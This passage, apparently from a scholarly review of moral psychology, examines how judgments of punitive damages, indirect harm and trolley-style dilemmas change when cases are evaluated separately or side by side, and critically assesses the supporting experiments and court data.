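For the ranking to reverse between modes, the injury must be worse than the fraud, but by less than the gap between a typical injury and a typical fraud. Here the gaps are 20 and 30, so both conditions hold. A scratched finger is less serious than a ruinous fraud, so that pair would fail the first condition, and the fraud would rank higher in both modes. An injury at 80 would fail the second, because it would look worse than the fraud even when the two were judged separately.

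Two injury cases share a norm, so n_I − n_F is zero. No difference can be both above and below zero, so the ranking can't reverse. Sunstein and colleagues conclude the same without the algebra, saying that severe burns rank above a sprained ankle whether people judge them separately or together. Their 1997 study offers some support. Participants judged one case before seeing any others, then judged nine more of the same kind. Seeing similar cases made serious cases look more serious and mild ones milder, but didn't change the basic moral intuitions.

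This argument rules out only reversals that normalization causes. Two cases in the same category, such as Hsee's two music dictionaries or the wrongs of Moss and Reed, can still rank differently when judged separately and together if one of their attributes is hard to judge alone. So cases within a category should keep their order only if people can judge the important facts of each one without comparing it to the other.

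### An injury beside a fraud

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* contains the main test of what happens across categories. A survey firm recruited 1,035 people from Travis County who were eligible for jury service. Each received one pair of legal cases and one pair of public causes from this list:

| Pair | Physical injury or threat to health | Financial loss or threat to the environment |
|---|---|---|
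| A | A childproof safety cap fails and a child needs a hospital stay | A company sells repainted cars as new to a leasing agency |
| B | A surgeon ignores standard safety rules and injures a patient | A distributor breaks a contract and damages a supplier's business |
| C | A defective steering system fails and injures a driver | A trustee manipulates a trust fund to enrich a favoured client |
| D | Detecting skin cancer in farm workers | Cleaning up and protecting dolphin breeding sites |
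| E | Research on a bone marrow cancer in the elderly | Protecting coral reefs by banning cyanide fishing |
| F | Replacing lead-based paint in low-income areas | Protecting elephants from ivory poachers |

Each legal case was about 200 words long. In every case, the defendant was a large company with annual profits of around $150 million, and the plaintiff had received $500,000 in compensation. Keeping these figures constant matters because both can influence punitive awards.

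A third of the participants used rating scales, choosing a punishment from 0 to 8 for each legal case and rating from 0 to 6 how satisfying it would be to contribute to each public cause. The other two thirds answered in dollars, stating the punitive damages they would impose and the most they would contribute to the cause.

Participants first judged one legal case and one cause in isolation. They then saw the other half of each pair. Someone who had started with the failed safety cap, for example, learned about the repainted cars and had to say whether that company deserved less punishment, more, or the same. Participants then judged the new case on the scale they had used before.

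Sunstein and colleagues predicted that the injuries and the threats to health would gain from the comparison. People tend to think that physical harm is worse than financial harm, and that harm to humans is worse than harm to other species. In the terms of the previous section, those worse harms are more prominent. The researchers believed that most people share this ranking, but said they had no formal evidence for it. In separate evaluation, people compare an injury with other injuries, so belonging to a more prominent category doesn't make it seem worse. When they compare it directly with a fraud, they easily notice the difference between the categories.

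The results matched the prediction. For the injury cases, the median award, averaged over the three pairs, rose from $1 million in separate evaluation to $2.25 million after a comparison with a financial case, and it rose in each pair. The median awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. Public causes showed the same pattern. After comparing the two kinds of programme, people valued those for human health more and those for the environment slightly less or about the same. The gap between the two kinds of harm changed significantly (p < .001) in all four parts of the experiment (legal cases and public causes, each measured in ratings and in dollars).

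The ratings moved as well as the dollars, so the translation problem can't be the whole explanation. The dollar results are also striking because dollars, like centimetres, are supposed to mean the same thing in every context. A person who calls an eagle large and a cabin small is following a convention of language, but a person who estimated their sizes in centimetres and gave the eagle the larger number would be wrong. Similarly, a company that pays $1 million for an injury loses the same amount whether or not the jury was thinking about fraud.

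Sunstein and colleagues call their results "judgment reversals", a label they use for any large shift between joint and separate evaluation. Their test, like Hsee's, shows that a gap changed between the two modes. It doesn't show that the financial cases reliably ranked above the injuries in separate evaluation, and no participant judged the same injury in both modes.

### Why only one side moved

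Nearly all the movement was in the injury case, although if comparison restores the difference between two categories, we might expect the injury to go up and the fraud to go down by similar amounts. Sunstein and colleagues explain this with earlier research on similarity by the psychologist Amos Tversky. A comparison has a subject and a reference point, and swapping them changes the result. For example, people judge China to be more different from North Korea than North Korea is from China. In general, the contrast seems larger when the more prominent item is the subject.

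In the experiment, the second case was always the subject of the comparison and the first was the reference point. People who judged the injury second compared it with the fraud, saw a large contrast, and raised the award. People who judged the fraud second compared it with the injury, saw a smaller contrast, and barely lowered the award. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A test could have people reconsider their first case after seeing the second, which would make the injury the subject for those who had judged it first.

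A bigger difficulty with the same feature of the design is that it mixes the effect of comparison with the effect of order, since every judgment in isolation came before the comparative ones. But a simple order effect can't explain the results, because awards for the financial cases would also have risen if people had just become harsher with practice.

Participants' wish to be consistent with their own first answer might explain part of the results that the theory attributes to outrage. A participant who has awarded $1 million against the seller of repainted cars, and then circles "more" for the safety cap, has almost committed to a figure above $1 million, whatever they would have awarded had they seen both cases first. Their first award has become a modulus for the second. Showing both cases before anyone answers would remove this problem. So would a control group that judged two injuries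 in a row, because the award for the second injury should rise much less if the change of category is what matters.

The experiment is still good evidence that people punish an injury more heavily when they are also thinking about a fraud. It is weaker evidence about how much of the increase comes from seeing the two kinds of case together and how much comes from having already given a number for one of them.

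### Fines for birds and fines for workplaces

Legislators face a similar problem when they set fines, although they usually consider a whole category at once. Sunstein and colleagues compared the maximum civil penalties in several American laws. The maximum was $7,000 for a serious violation of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. They doubted that the public would approve if it saw the two figures side by side. Within each area of law the penalties seemed sensible to them, with worse violations generally carrying larger fines.

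This evidence is much weaker than the experiment. Nobody asked members of the public to judge the fines, either separately or together. The pattern is also less consistent than the comparison with wild birds suggests, since the maximum fines for violating the laws that protect bald eagles and African elephants were $5,000, below the figure for workplaces. And Sunstein and colleagues are confident that political pressure is a large part of the reason workplace fines are low.

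Another objection came from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who argued in a 2002 commentary that a low federal fine may make sense if state law adds another penalty or if inspectors enforce the rule more often. In their reply, *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) agreed that these things matter but found it implausible that anyone had considered them when setting the fines.

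### The dispute over real awards

Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells (2002), in *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, accept these experiments as sound but argue that court records don't show the erratic punishment they suggest. Real juries rarely award punitive damages, and mostly confine them to intentional misconduct. When they do award them, the amount tends to rise with the compensation. People and businesses also manage to plan around the legal system, they argue, whereas a truly incoherent one should be "on the verge of collapse". They suggest that the legal system limits the errors of individual judgment, for example through appeals and settlements that moderate extreme awards.

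Eisenberg and colleagues also worked out what the theory implies for real courts. A jury sees one case, but a judge sees many kinds of case over a career and might compare them. If so, three things should follow:

- Juries should award punitive damages in about the same proportion to compensation whether or not the victim suffered a bodily injury.
- The kind of harm should make more difference to judges than to juries.
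- In cases of bodily injury, judges should award more punitive damages than juries, relative to compensation.

The last prediction is surprising because critics of large awards usually blame juries. The data supported all three predictions, though Eisenberg and colleagues called the support modest.

Sunstein and colleagues welcomed the result and argued that the tests had been unfavourable to them. The amount of compensation reflects the harm but not how outrageously the defendant behaved, so the analysis left out half of punitive intent. The cases without bodily injury included some, such as sexual harassment and racial discrimination, that many people may consider very serious. There was also no direct evidence that judges compare cases across categories without being told to.

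Both sides face a difficulty if judges don't make such comparisons, because judges' awards then can't confirm the theory, and some other difference between judges and juries must explain the results.

The reply makes two arguments about how orderly awards are, one of which concerns the measure. The studies that found a close link between punitive damages and compensation explained less than half of the variation (46–47%), and they analysed the logarithms of awards. Awards of $10,000 and $1 million have base-10 logarithms of 4 and 6, which looks like a modest difference, but the defendant has to pay 100 times as many dollars in the second case.

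The other argument is that awards can be predictable without being coherent. Jurors who don't know what sum to choose will start from an available number, most obviously the compensation. Compensation is usually much larger in financial cases than in personal injury cases, so punitive damages will be larger too, even when the injury cases involve worse behaviour. Anyone who knew the compensation could predict this pattern, but jurors might reject it if they saw the cases together. Sunstein and colleagues had preliminary evidence that compensation has less influence when people compare cases directly.

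A legal system could be full of inconsistencies between distant cases and cause little protest, because people seldom look at the whole pattern. Sunstein and colleagues imagine a presidential candidate who proves in a speech that punitive damages are too low in one category of cases compared with another. They doubt that anyone would care much.

Later court data make the disagreement clearer but don't settle it. *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) analysed 11,610 trials that plaintiffs had won in large American counties. Fewer than 5% led to punitive damages. Judges awarded them more often than juries in bodily injury cases other than motor accidents, and less often in financial cases. We would expect this if experience of many kinds of case makes judges take injuries more seriously.

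However, the analysis found no substantial difference between judges and juries in how the size of punitive damages related to compensation. The median award was 0.62 times the compensation in jury trials and 0.66 times in trials before a judge. So the later data support a difference in how often judges and juries award punitive damages, but not a clear difference in how much they award. Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues also warn that juries hear more injury and other tort claims, while judges hear more contract disputes. Even within one category, people who choose a jury may have different cases from those who choose a judge, and only an experiment that gave judges and juries the same cases could rule out this explanation.

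The largest awards look less orderly. Hersch and Viscusi (2004), in *Punitive Damages*, found 63 awards of $100 million or more, 95% of them made by juries. These jury awards were highly unpredictable and not significantly correlated with compensatory damages. Studying only very large awards selects for extreme decisions, so the results can't show what a typical jury does, but companies fear these awards most.

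The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, over the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez. The Court cut the punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $500 million, partly out of concern that juries are unpredictable. In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) objected that the Court had based this concern on figures from one of their own articles, though the Court had acknowledged that empirical studies undercut the criticism of punitive damages. Vidmar (2004) attacked the experiments more directly, accusing the work of Sunstein and colleagues on punitive damages of "Avoidance, Error and Overreaching" in the subtitle of *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*.

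Most of this argument is about whether awards are predictable, which bears on the translation problem. The claim about comparison has had much less scrutiny. Sunstein's 2024 retrospective repeats that outrage depends on the category and that people may therefore produce a pattern of punishments they would reject if they saw it, but it reports no new experiment testing this. The best evidence is still the study of 1,035 Texans, in which the comparison always came second.

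## Harm done through someone else

In 2005, the drug company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Ovation raised the prices, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept making the drugs and presumably shared in the profit, either through the sale of the rights or through manufacturing revenue. Would people have blamed Merck more if it had raised the prices itself?

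In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Paharia, Kassam and colleagues used the case to study *indirect agency*, or causing harm through another person or organisation. Stanley Milgram had already found that people in a version of his obedience experiments were more willing to have a victim shocked when they could direct someone else to do it. Paharia and colleagues instead studied how observers judge people who cause harm, and predicted that observers would be lenient towards indirect harm in separate evaluation but that joint evaluation would reduce or remove the leniency.

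In the Texan study of punitive damages, people always judged a case on its own before comparing it with another. Here, different people did the separate and joint evaluations, and those in the joint group saw both cases before answering.

### Selling the rights to a drug

In Experiment 1A, 150 people recruited online read about company X, which made a cancer drug for $2.50 a pill and sold it for $3. One group read that X raised the price to $9, which made the drug worth $10 million more to X. Another group read that X sold the rights for $12 million to a smaller company, Y, which raised the price to $15 to recover its costs. Both groups rated how unethical X's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

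A third group read both versions and rated which one showed X behaving more unethically, on a scale from −5 (the direct price rise was much worse) to 5 (the sale was much worse).

Two more experiments used the same design with other harms. In 1B, a property developer either cleaned up only 40% of the toxic waste on a site before building homes there, or sold the land to another developer who built on it without cleaning it up. In 1C, an electricity company either cut back its own pollution controls, which increased pollution by 25%, or sold the plant to a company whose cuts increased pollution by 75%.

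| Experiment | Direct harm, rated alone | Greater indirect harm, rated alone | Comparison (above 0, indirect harm is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: drug price (150 people) | 6.85 | 5.05 | +0.94 |
| 1B: toxic land (165 people) | 7.09 | 5.80 | +1.17 |
| 1C: air pollution (69 people) | 6.92 | 5.21 | +2.81 |

In separate evaluation, people judged the company more harshly when it did the harm itself, even though the indirect route did more harm. In joint evaluation, they judged the indirect route more harshly. The separate and joint results were both statistically significant in all three experiments, which was not true of any of Hsee's four experiments. However, the large joint result in 1C comes from only 21 people, and opinions in the joint groups varied widely. In 1A the standard deviation was 2.76, almost three times the average, so many people probably saw no difference or thought the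 direct price rise was worse.

### A different scale and a greater harm

These three experiments changed the response scale along with the evaluation mode. People who saw one case rated it, while people who saw both answered a comparative question. Paharia and colleagues argue that asking for a comparison is natural when both cases are in view, and that earlier research had done the same. They also argue that the choice made their prediction harder to confirm, because they needed significant effects in opposite directions, whereas a change in the gap between the two cases would have been enough with a single scale.

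This is a demanding statistical test, but it doesn't show whether the reversal came from seeing the cases together or from using a different response scale. When people are asked which of two cases is more unethical, they may look for a difference they can point to, such as the obvious one between $15 and $9. They might have paid less attention to it if they had rated each case from 1 to 10 with both in view.

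Experiment 4 avoids this problem. In it, 743 people rated how likely they would be to hire a house cleaner, from 0 to 10, in an area where the minimum wage was $8 an hour and nobody could live above the poverty level on much less. The options were to hire a worker directly for $7 an hour or to pay a cleaning firm $6.50 an hour. People were more willing to hire through the firm in separate evaluation (3.61 against 3.05), but more willing to hire the worker directly in joint evaluation (3.92 against 3.44).

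The result in separate evaluation narrowly missed significance (p = .06), but the shift between modes is clearer, with a t of about 2.8 on Hsee's test, using the standard errors implied by the two results. So the mode can change the gap even when the scale stays the same. However, participants were saying what they would do, and they may have had reasons that weren't moral. Convenience could explain some of the firm's appeal in separate evaluation, though price can't explain why people who saw both options leaned towards the more expensive one.

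In every experiment described so far, the indirect route also did more harm. Paharia and colleagues paired the two deliberately, because a reversal requires each option to be worse in one respect. But as with Moss's spill and Reed's lie, we can't tell from the reversal which weight changed. Comparing the cases may have made people less willing to excuse indirect harm, or more attentive to the size of the harm.

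### What the company knew and controlled

Experiments 2A and 2B held the harm constant, with the pill ending up at $9 in every version. In 2A, 518 Kentucky residents each rated one version. In 2B, 43 people from Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four together on the same ten-point scale.

| What company X did | Rated alone (2A) | Rated with the other versions (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
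| Sold the rights to Y, which raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing that Y would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Kept the drug and paid Y to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

In the last version, Y sold the drug under its own name for a fee of $100,000 and the $10 million gain went to X, so X knew about the price rise and controlled it. People in separate evaluation still rated X as significantly less unethical than when it raised the price itself. In joint evaluation, people rated only the plain sale, which left X's knowledge unclear, as significantly less unethical than the direct price rise. Paharia and colleagues conclude that people who reflect on indirect harm excuse it only when the harm-doer may not have foreseen or controlled the result.

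This claim is stronger than the data support. The gap between raising the price directly and paying Y to do it was 0.83 in separate evaluation (2A) and 0.16 in joint evaluation (2B). Other gaps in 2B have a standard error of about 0.4. If the standard error of this gap is similar, the true gap in joint evaluation could be as large as the one in 2A. The two experiments also drew on different populations, so the evaluation mode may not be the only reason the gaps differed.

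The original reversal, in Experiment 1A, probably came mostly from people giving more weight to the harm when they compared the cases, rather than from their becoming less lenient about the sale. When X simply sold the rights, X's advantage from selling was 1.60 points in separate evaluation and 1.36 in joint evaluation, so comparison barely reduced people's leniency. Experiment 1A also used a plain sale, with nothing about what X knew. This explanation fits the evaluability hypothesis, because someone who reads only about the $15 pill doesn't learn that the price would have stopped at $9 if X had kept the drug. Another explanation, closer to justifiability, is that comparison stops people from relying on an excuse they can't defend, but it depends on the less precise results for knowledge and control.

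### The unasked question about motive

Paharia and colleagues suggest that people who see only the indirect route are lenient towards a company that knew what would happen because they don't think to ask why it took that route. They tested this in Experiment 3 with 142 people in and around Harvard. One group rated the direct price rise and gave it 6.36. Two other groups read about the sale in which X knew that Y would raise the price. Both also read that X might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity, and rated how much this motive had influenced X.

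People who rated X's ethics before considering the motive gave the company 4.40. Those who considered the motive first gave the company 5.42, which cut the gap with the direct price rise roughly in half. The two groups did not differ significantly in how influential they thought the motive was. People seem to have found the motive believable once someone mentioned it, but many didn't think of it on their own.

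Paharia and colleagues argue that joint evaluation has a similar effect, because seeing the direct route makes people wonder why the company avoided it. That is plausible, but nobody in Experiment 3 compared two cases. People who read about the motive also read that X had sold the drug instead of raising the price itself, so either the motive or the mention of the direct alternative could have made their ratings harsher.

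The argument matters for courts, where a jury usually sees one case. American law treats someone who hires a killer no more leniently than someone who commits the murder in person. Paharia and colleagues suggest that juries may be more lenient toward the person who hires the killer, although they tested judgments of companies, not criminal verdicts.

### Killing one person to save five or a hundred

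Indirectness can also be physical. Someone may kill with their own hands or set off a chain of events that kills. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of indirectness in sacrificial dilemmas, where a person kills one victim to save several others, as in trolley cases. They ran six studies with 719 participants in total and preregistered five of them, recording their plans before collecting the data.

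*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a conference poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports an experiment with 305 people. It used six pairs of stories, with settings such as a submarine, a nuclear plant and a shark attack. In one story of each pair, someone killed a person directly and with great violence to save 100 others. In the other, someone killed a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save five. One group rated only the direct killings, another only the indirect killings, and a third saw both stories in each pair on the same page. Everyone rated how morally right or wrong the action was on the same scale, where higher numbers mean more right.

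| Mode | Direct killing that saves 100 | Indirect killing that saves 5 | Lead of direct killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.13 | 1.32 | −1.19 |
| Joint | 0.59 | 0.50 | +0.09 |

The lead changed by 1.28 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (Hsee's test, t = 2.61, p = .010). Because the scale stayed the same, this is cleaner evidence for an effect of evaluation mode than Experiments 1A to 1C on indirect agency. But in joint evaluation, direct killing led by only 0.09 points, about 3% of a standard deviation, which is practically a tie. Direct killing lost its disadvantage when people saw both stories, but the experiment gives almost no evidence that they came to regard it as the better action.

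Most of the change came from the indirect killing. Its rating was 0.82 points lower in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, while the rating of the direct killing was 0.46 points higher. One possible reason is that saving five people seems less impressive beside saving 100.

Landy and colleagues also had the same people judge the stories in both modes, and the average ranking reversed again. Differences between the groups of people therefore can't explain the reversal, and at least some individuals must have changed their answers. As with the three dictionary buyers, though, it doesn't follow that most of them reversed their ranking.

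### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

In other studies, Landy and colleagues showed participants both killings together and varied the response format. Some participants chose the action that was more morally right, and some rated both actions. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number of lives to make the two actions equally right.

The poster by Landy and colleagues reports how often people favoured the direct killing that saved 100:

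| Participants | Choosing | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 people, each doing one task | 60% | not tested | 92% |
| 93 people, each doing one task | not tested | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, matching and one other task about two weeks apart | 54% | 52% | 86% |

Choosing between two cases and rating them with both in view gave almost the same result. This weakens the objection to the changed scale in the experiments on indirect agency, because the comparative question may not have mattered much.

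But choices and ratings don't always agree. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) asked how severely people should be punished for negligence, such as driving drunk and hitting someone. In each pair of stories, one person was more negligent and the other caused a worse outcome. Choices depended mainly on the outcome, while ratings depended more on how negligent the person had been. Asking directly which company behaved worse could similarly have drawn attention to the $15 pill. The objection therefore still has some force against Experiments 1A to 1C, but not against the results that used the same scale in joint and separate evaluation.

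In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, a follow-up with the same pairs of killings, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) asked 115 people how strongly they believed that each action was forbidden, permissible or required. Answers again reversed between tasks, and matching produced more utilitarian judgments, which favour saving more lives. Because matching takes more thought than choosing or rating, Hamblen and colleagues interpret this as support for the theory that reflection makes people more utilitarian.

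Another possibility is that matching just makes people think about numbers. Lemli and Landy acknowledge that studies of these dilemmas usually give the lives saved as a number and describe the directness of the harm in words, but they don't consider this a serious problem because lives are naturally countable. However, Vazquez and colleagues varied which attribute was numerical, stating how many beers a driver had drunk in some stories and how many people had died in others. People's matching answers depended mostly on whichever attribute was given as a number, so it is risky to treat those answers as considered moral views.

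A question can also limit the views people can express. Landy and colleagues gave about 50 people six stories and asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 others. On average, they said yes in 4.0 of the stories. Another group stated how many lives the killing would have to save to be right, and their answers implied that killing one to save 50 was right in an average of 5.6 stories. The second group had to give a number, so anyone who thought no number could justify the killing could show it only by writing an enormous one.

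Among the 134 students, those who said they trusted their intuitions were more prone to the reversal between matching and the other tasks, but the correlation was weak (r = .24).

### Does the preference for indirect harm hold up?

Royzman and Baron (2002) found that people who compared direct and indirect ways of causing the same harm judged the direct way to be more wrong. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated part of that work with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online.

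They used two of the original stories. In one, an official breaks the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver, either by lowering the man's priority score by 20 points or by raising everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper has to stop a parasite that threatens the zoo's 200 species. The keeper can painlessly poison the animals the parasite breeds in, which will make five species extinct, or treat the parasite with a poison that will also wipe out five species.

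Both groups judged the direct option to be more wrong in both stories, so the basic preference replicated. The effect was smaller than in the original study, at least among the Americans. The original difference was 0.70 standard deviations across eight stories, while the American sample, by far the largest, gave 0.24 for the liver story and 0.36 for the zoo story. Ziano and colleagues got about 0.47 for each story when they pooled their two samples with the larger original estimate.

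Most people don't show a strong preference either way. The averages and standard deviations for the American sample imply that about 55% thought the two ways of denying the man a liver were equally wrong, about 30% thought the direct way was worse, and 15% thought the indirect way was worse. For the zoo, the figures were roughly 40%, 43% and 17%. Some people thought the direct option was more likely to cause harm, so part of the preference for the indirect option may reflect that belief.

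Among people who compared the zookeeper's two options and thought one was worse, more than twice as many picked the direct option as the indirect one. This is some evidence against the claim that comparison removes leniency towards indirect harm. Uncertainty about the outcome shouldn't excuse the indirect option, because the zookeeper is sure in both cases that five species will be lost. But the zookeeper doesn't act through anyone else, and people may be less forgiving of a company that pays another firm to raise its prices. The 43 people in Experiment 2B compared cases of that kind, but they were too few to show whether the leniency disappears.

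## Sacrificial dilemmas: which moral principle survives comparison

In the paired killings that Landy, Lemli and colleagues used, one killing was more violent and direct, and the other saved fewer people, so someone who changed their mind on seeing both could have had several reasons. Trolley problems, in which a runaway train threatens a group of workers, allow a more precise test because a small change to the story can set one moral principle against another.

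### Three cases and three principles

In the *divert* case, a bystander can flip a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of the group. In the *push* case, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In the *drop* case, the man is standing on a trapdoor, and flipping a switch drops him in front of the train.

Most people accept diverting and reject pushing. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) asked 71 undergraduates about 14 dilemmas and scored their answers from 0 for a firm no to 1 for a firm yes. Diverting averaged 0.73 and pushing averaged 0.10, though both acts kill one person to save five.

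Three principles give different advice about these cases:

- *Utilitarianism*, in its simplest form, is the principle of saving the most lives. It supports acting in all three cases.
- The *action principle* is "do no harm". It rules out killing the one person, whatever the benefit, so it supports doing nothing.
- The *intention principle* is "do no intended harm", which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. It forbids using a person's death as a means, but allows a death that is a foreseen side effect of saving more people.

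Only the intention principle fits the usual answers. It permits diverting the train because the worker's death on the side track doesn't help save the others, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. It forbids dropping or pushing the man because his body stops the train.

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, studied how people answer when they face two of these cases at once. They used the drop case instead of the push case because people object to physical contact in itself, and this way both cases needed only a switch. In the joint condition, the participant stands between two tracks. Dropping a man on the left would save five workers, and diverting the train on the right would kill one worker and save three. There is time to flip one switch or neither.

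| Principle | Divert case alone | Drop case alone | Both emergencies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Divert | Drop | Drop (4 people die) |
| Do no harm | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing (8 die) |
| Do no intended harm | Divert | Do nothing | Divert (6 die) |

Because diverting saves only three people, each option in the joint dilemma fits exactly one principle. The death toll from diverting is also midway between those of the other two options, so diverting doesn't look more similar to one than to the other. A difference in similarity can itself affect choices.

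### From the most popular option to the least

In Experiment 1, 300 people recruited online read about the divert case, the drop case or both, and said what they would do. Experiment 2 repeated this with 201 people. Another 309 people said what they *should* do, in case some participants thought it right to drop the man but couldn't imagine doing it.

| Experiment and question | Divert, judged alone | Drop, judged alone | Together: drop | Together: divert | Together: do nothing |
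|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "would" | 75.5% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 37.2% |
| 2: "would" | 87.5% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| 2: "should" | 72.9% | 38.4% | 45.6% | 18.9% | 35.6% |

When people judged one case alone, far more would divert than would drop, even though dropping saved two more lives. When they faced both emergencies, dropping became the most common choice. Diverting became the least common, with few people choosing it, even though it was the middle option in number of deaths and people often compromise on a middle option.

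The wording made little difference. Compared with the "would" question, the "should" question produced slightly fewer answers in favor of dropping the man in separate evaluation and slightly more in joint evaluation. If many people had thought it right to drop him but been unwilling to do it, the "should" question would have produced clearly more such answers.

### Where the support for diverting went

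The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% overstates how many people gave up the intention principle. Someone who always saves the most lives would divert the train when that is the only way to save anyone, and would drop the man when that saves more people. This person chooses a different option in the joint dilemma without changing their principle.

The separate answers allow a rough correction. Across all three sets of results, 77% of people who saw only the divert case would divert, and 40% of those who saw only the drop case would drop. If everyone willing to drop would also divert, then 40% of people would act in both cases, as utilitarians do, and 23% would act in neither, as the action principle requires. The remaining 37% would divert but not drop, as the intention principle allows. If facing both emergencies changed nobody's principle, choices in the joint dilemma should split in the same proportions.

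| Choice in the joint dilemma | Expected from separate answers | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 40% | 44% |
| Divert | 37% | 20% |
| Do nothing | 23% | 36% |

Diverting still lost 17 percentage points, nearly half of its expected support. Doing nothing gained about 13 of those points and dropping only about 4. The gain for doing nothing is almost certainly not due to chance (p ≈ .001), but the gain for dropping could easily be (p ≈ .3). Both results come from pooled data, though. When Barak-Corren and colleagues tested the three sets separately, only one had significantly more people choosing to do nothing in the joint dilemma than in the divert case.

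Barak-Corren and colleagues describe a split under joint evaluation into two opposite camps, one holding that harming a person to save more people is always justified and the other that it never is. So joint evaluation didn't simply make people more utilitarian. Both camps are consistent in that they treat the two cases alike. But no participant judged the cases both jointly and separately, so the experiments can't show any individual joining a camp.

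Comparison often makes people pay more attention to outcomes, but utilitarianism gained little here, perhaps because each case already sets one life against several. People can see that five is more than one without looking at a second case, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts little change. Barak-Corren and colleagues also point out that refusing both options has a moral appeal that it lacks in shopping, where someone who picks neither ice cream goes without. Some people may also have done nothing because the choice was painful, rather than because they had a principle against acting.

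### When doing nothing is no longer an option

To learn more about the people who chose to do nothing, Barak-Corren and colleagues asked participants in the joint condition of Experiment 2 what they would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the train. The other five repeated their answer or gave none. Adding these second choices to everyone else's first choices gives 65% for dropping the man and 32% for diverting the train.

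Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that many people who have to abandon the action principle turn to utilitarianism instead of the intention principle. But a participant could drop the man without abandoning "do no harm". Each switch kills one person, so the two acts are equal under the action principle, and the number of people saved is an obvious tiebreaker. The second choices are better evidence about the intention principle, because more of these participants would have diverted if they had cared much about whether a death was a means or a side effect.

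Experiment 3 asked 330 people about the morality of each act, which left out the option of doing nothing. Those who saw one case rated how moral it would be to flip the switch, from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.04 for diverting and 5.00 for dropping. Those who saw both cases rated which act was more moral, from −5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better). Their average of −0.45 favored dropping, which reversed the ranking. Both results were statistically significant.

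The preference for dropping was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment also copied the design Paharia and colleagues had used for drug prices and pollution, so the change of response scale could partly explain the reversal.

### One new dilemma instead of two old ones

Facing both emergencies at once differs from looking at two cases side by side. In the divert case alone, someone who diverts the train saves three people and abandons nobody they could have saved. In the joint dilemma, diverting the train takes up the time they need to save five people on the other track. A participant could hold the same opinion of diverting in both conditions and still decide against it when it means leaving five people to die.

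Barak-Corren and colleagues designed the dilemma so that participants would have to reconcile their conflicting judgments. But the design mixes the effect of seeing another case with the effect of having another option. The extra option can easily explain why someone would move from diverting to dropping. It explains a move from diverting to doing nothing less well, since a person who does nothing saves neither the five workers nor the three. The increase in doing nothing is therefore the better evidence that people applied a different moral standard, unless they were avoiding a hard decision.

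Evidence from ordinary comparisons supports the same conclusion. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people judged the push and divert cases one after the other, as separate emergencies. People found diverting less acceptable after they had considered pushing. If the comparison had drawn their attention to the difference between a means and a side effect, diverting should have seemed more acceptable after pushing. However, these studies used the push case, so physical contact varied along with intention.

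In a more direct test, participants would read about two emergencies in different towns, with a different bystander in each, and judge what each bystander should do. They would see both cases, but saving people in one town would not harm anyone in the other.

### Officials who harm some to save others

Bartels came closer to this in two studies in which people rated decisions that others had already made. In one problem, an epidemic will kill 600 children unless they are vaccinated, but the vaccine will kill some of them. One official, Julie, doesn't want to kill any children, so she withholds the vaccine and all 600 die. Another official, Rich, calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 children and gives it anyway. The other six problems concerned birds, dolphins, fish, trees, jobs and poor people. In each, the official who acted caused a loss of 80%, and the official who refused to act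 allowed a loss of 100%.

First, 48 undergraduates rated the decisions one at a time, from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 8 (strongly approve). About two months later, 32 of them rated the decisions again on the same scale, but read about both officials before rating either. In each session, Bartels also asked which kinds of harm were "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". Psychologists call such an absolute rule a *protected value*.

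In separate evaluation, students' approval of harmful action averaged 4.30 when they held an absolute rule against the harm and 5.39 when they didn't. Their approval of officials who let the harm happen was almost the same with or without such a rule (4.07 against 4.17). In joint evaluation, the gap in approval of harmful action shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.3, averaged across the seven problems.

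The problems about children and birds show the largest effects of an absolute rule in separate evaluation:

| Problem | Absolute rule against the harm? | Alone: act | Alone: refuse | Together: act | Together: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | No | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Children | Yes | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Birds | No | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Birds | Yes | 3.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

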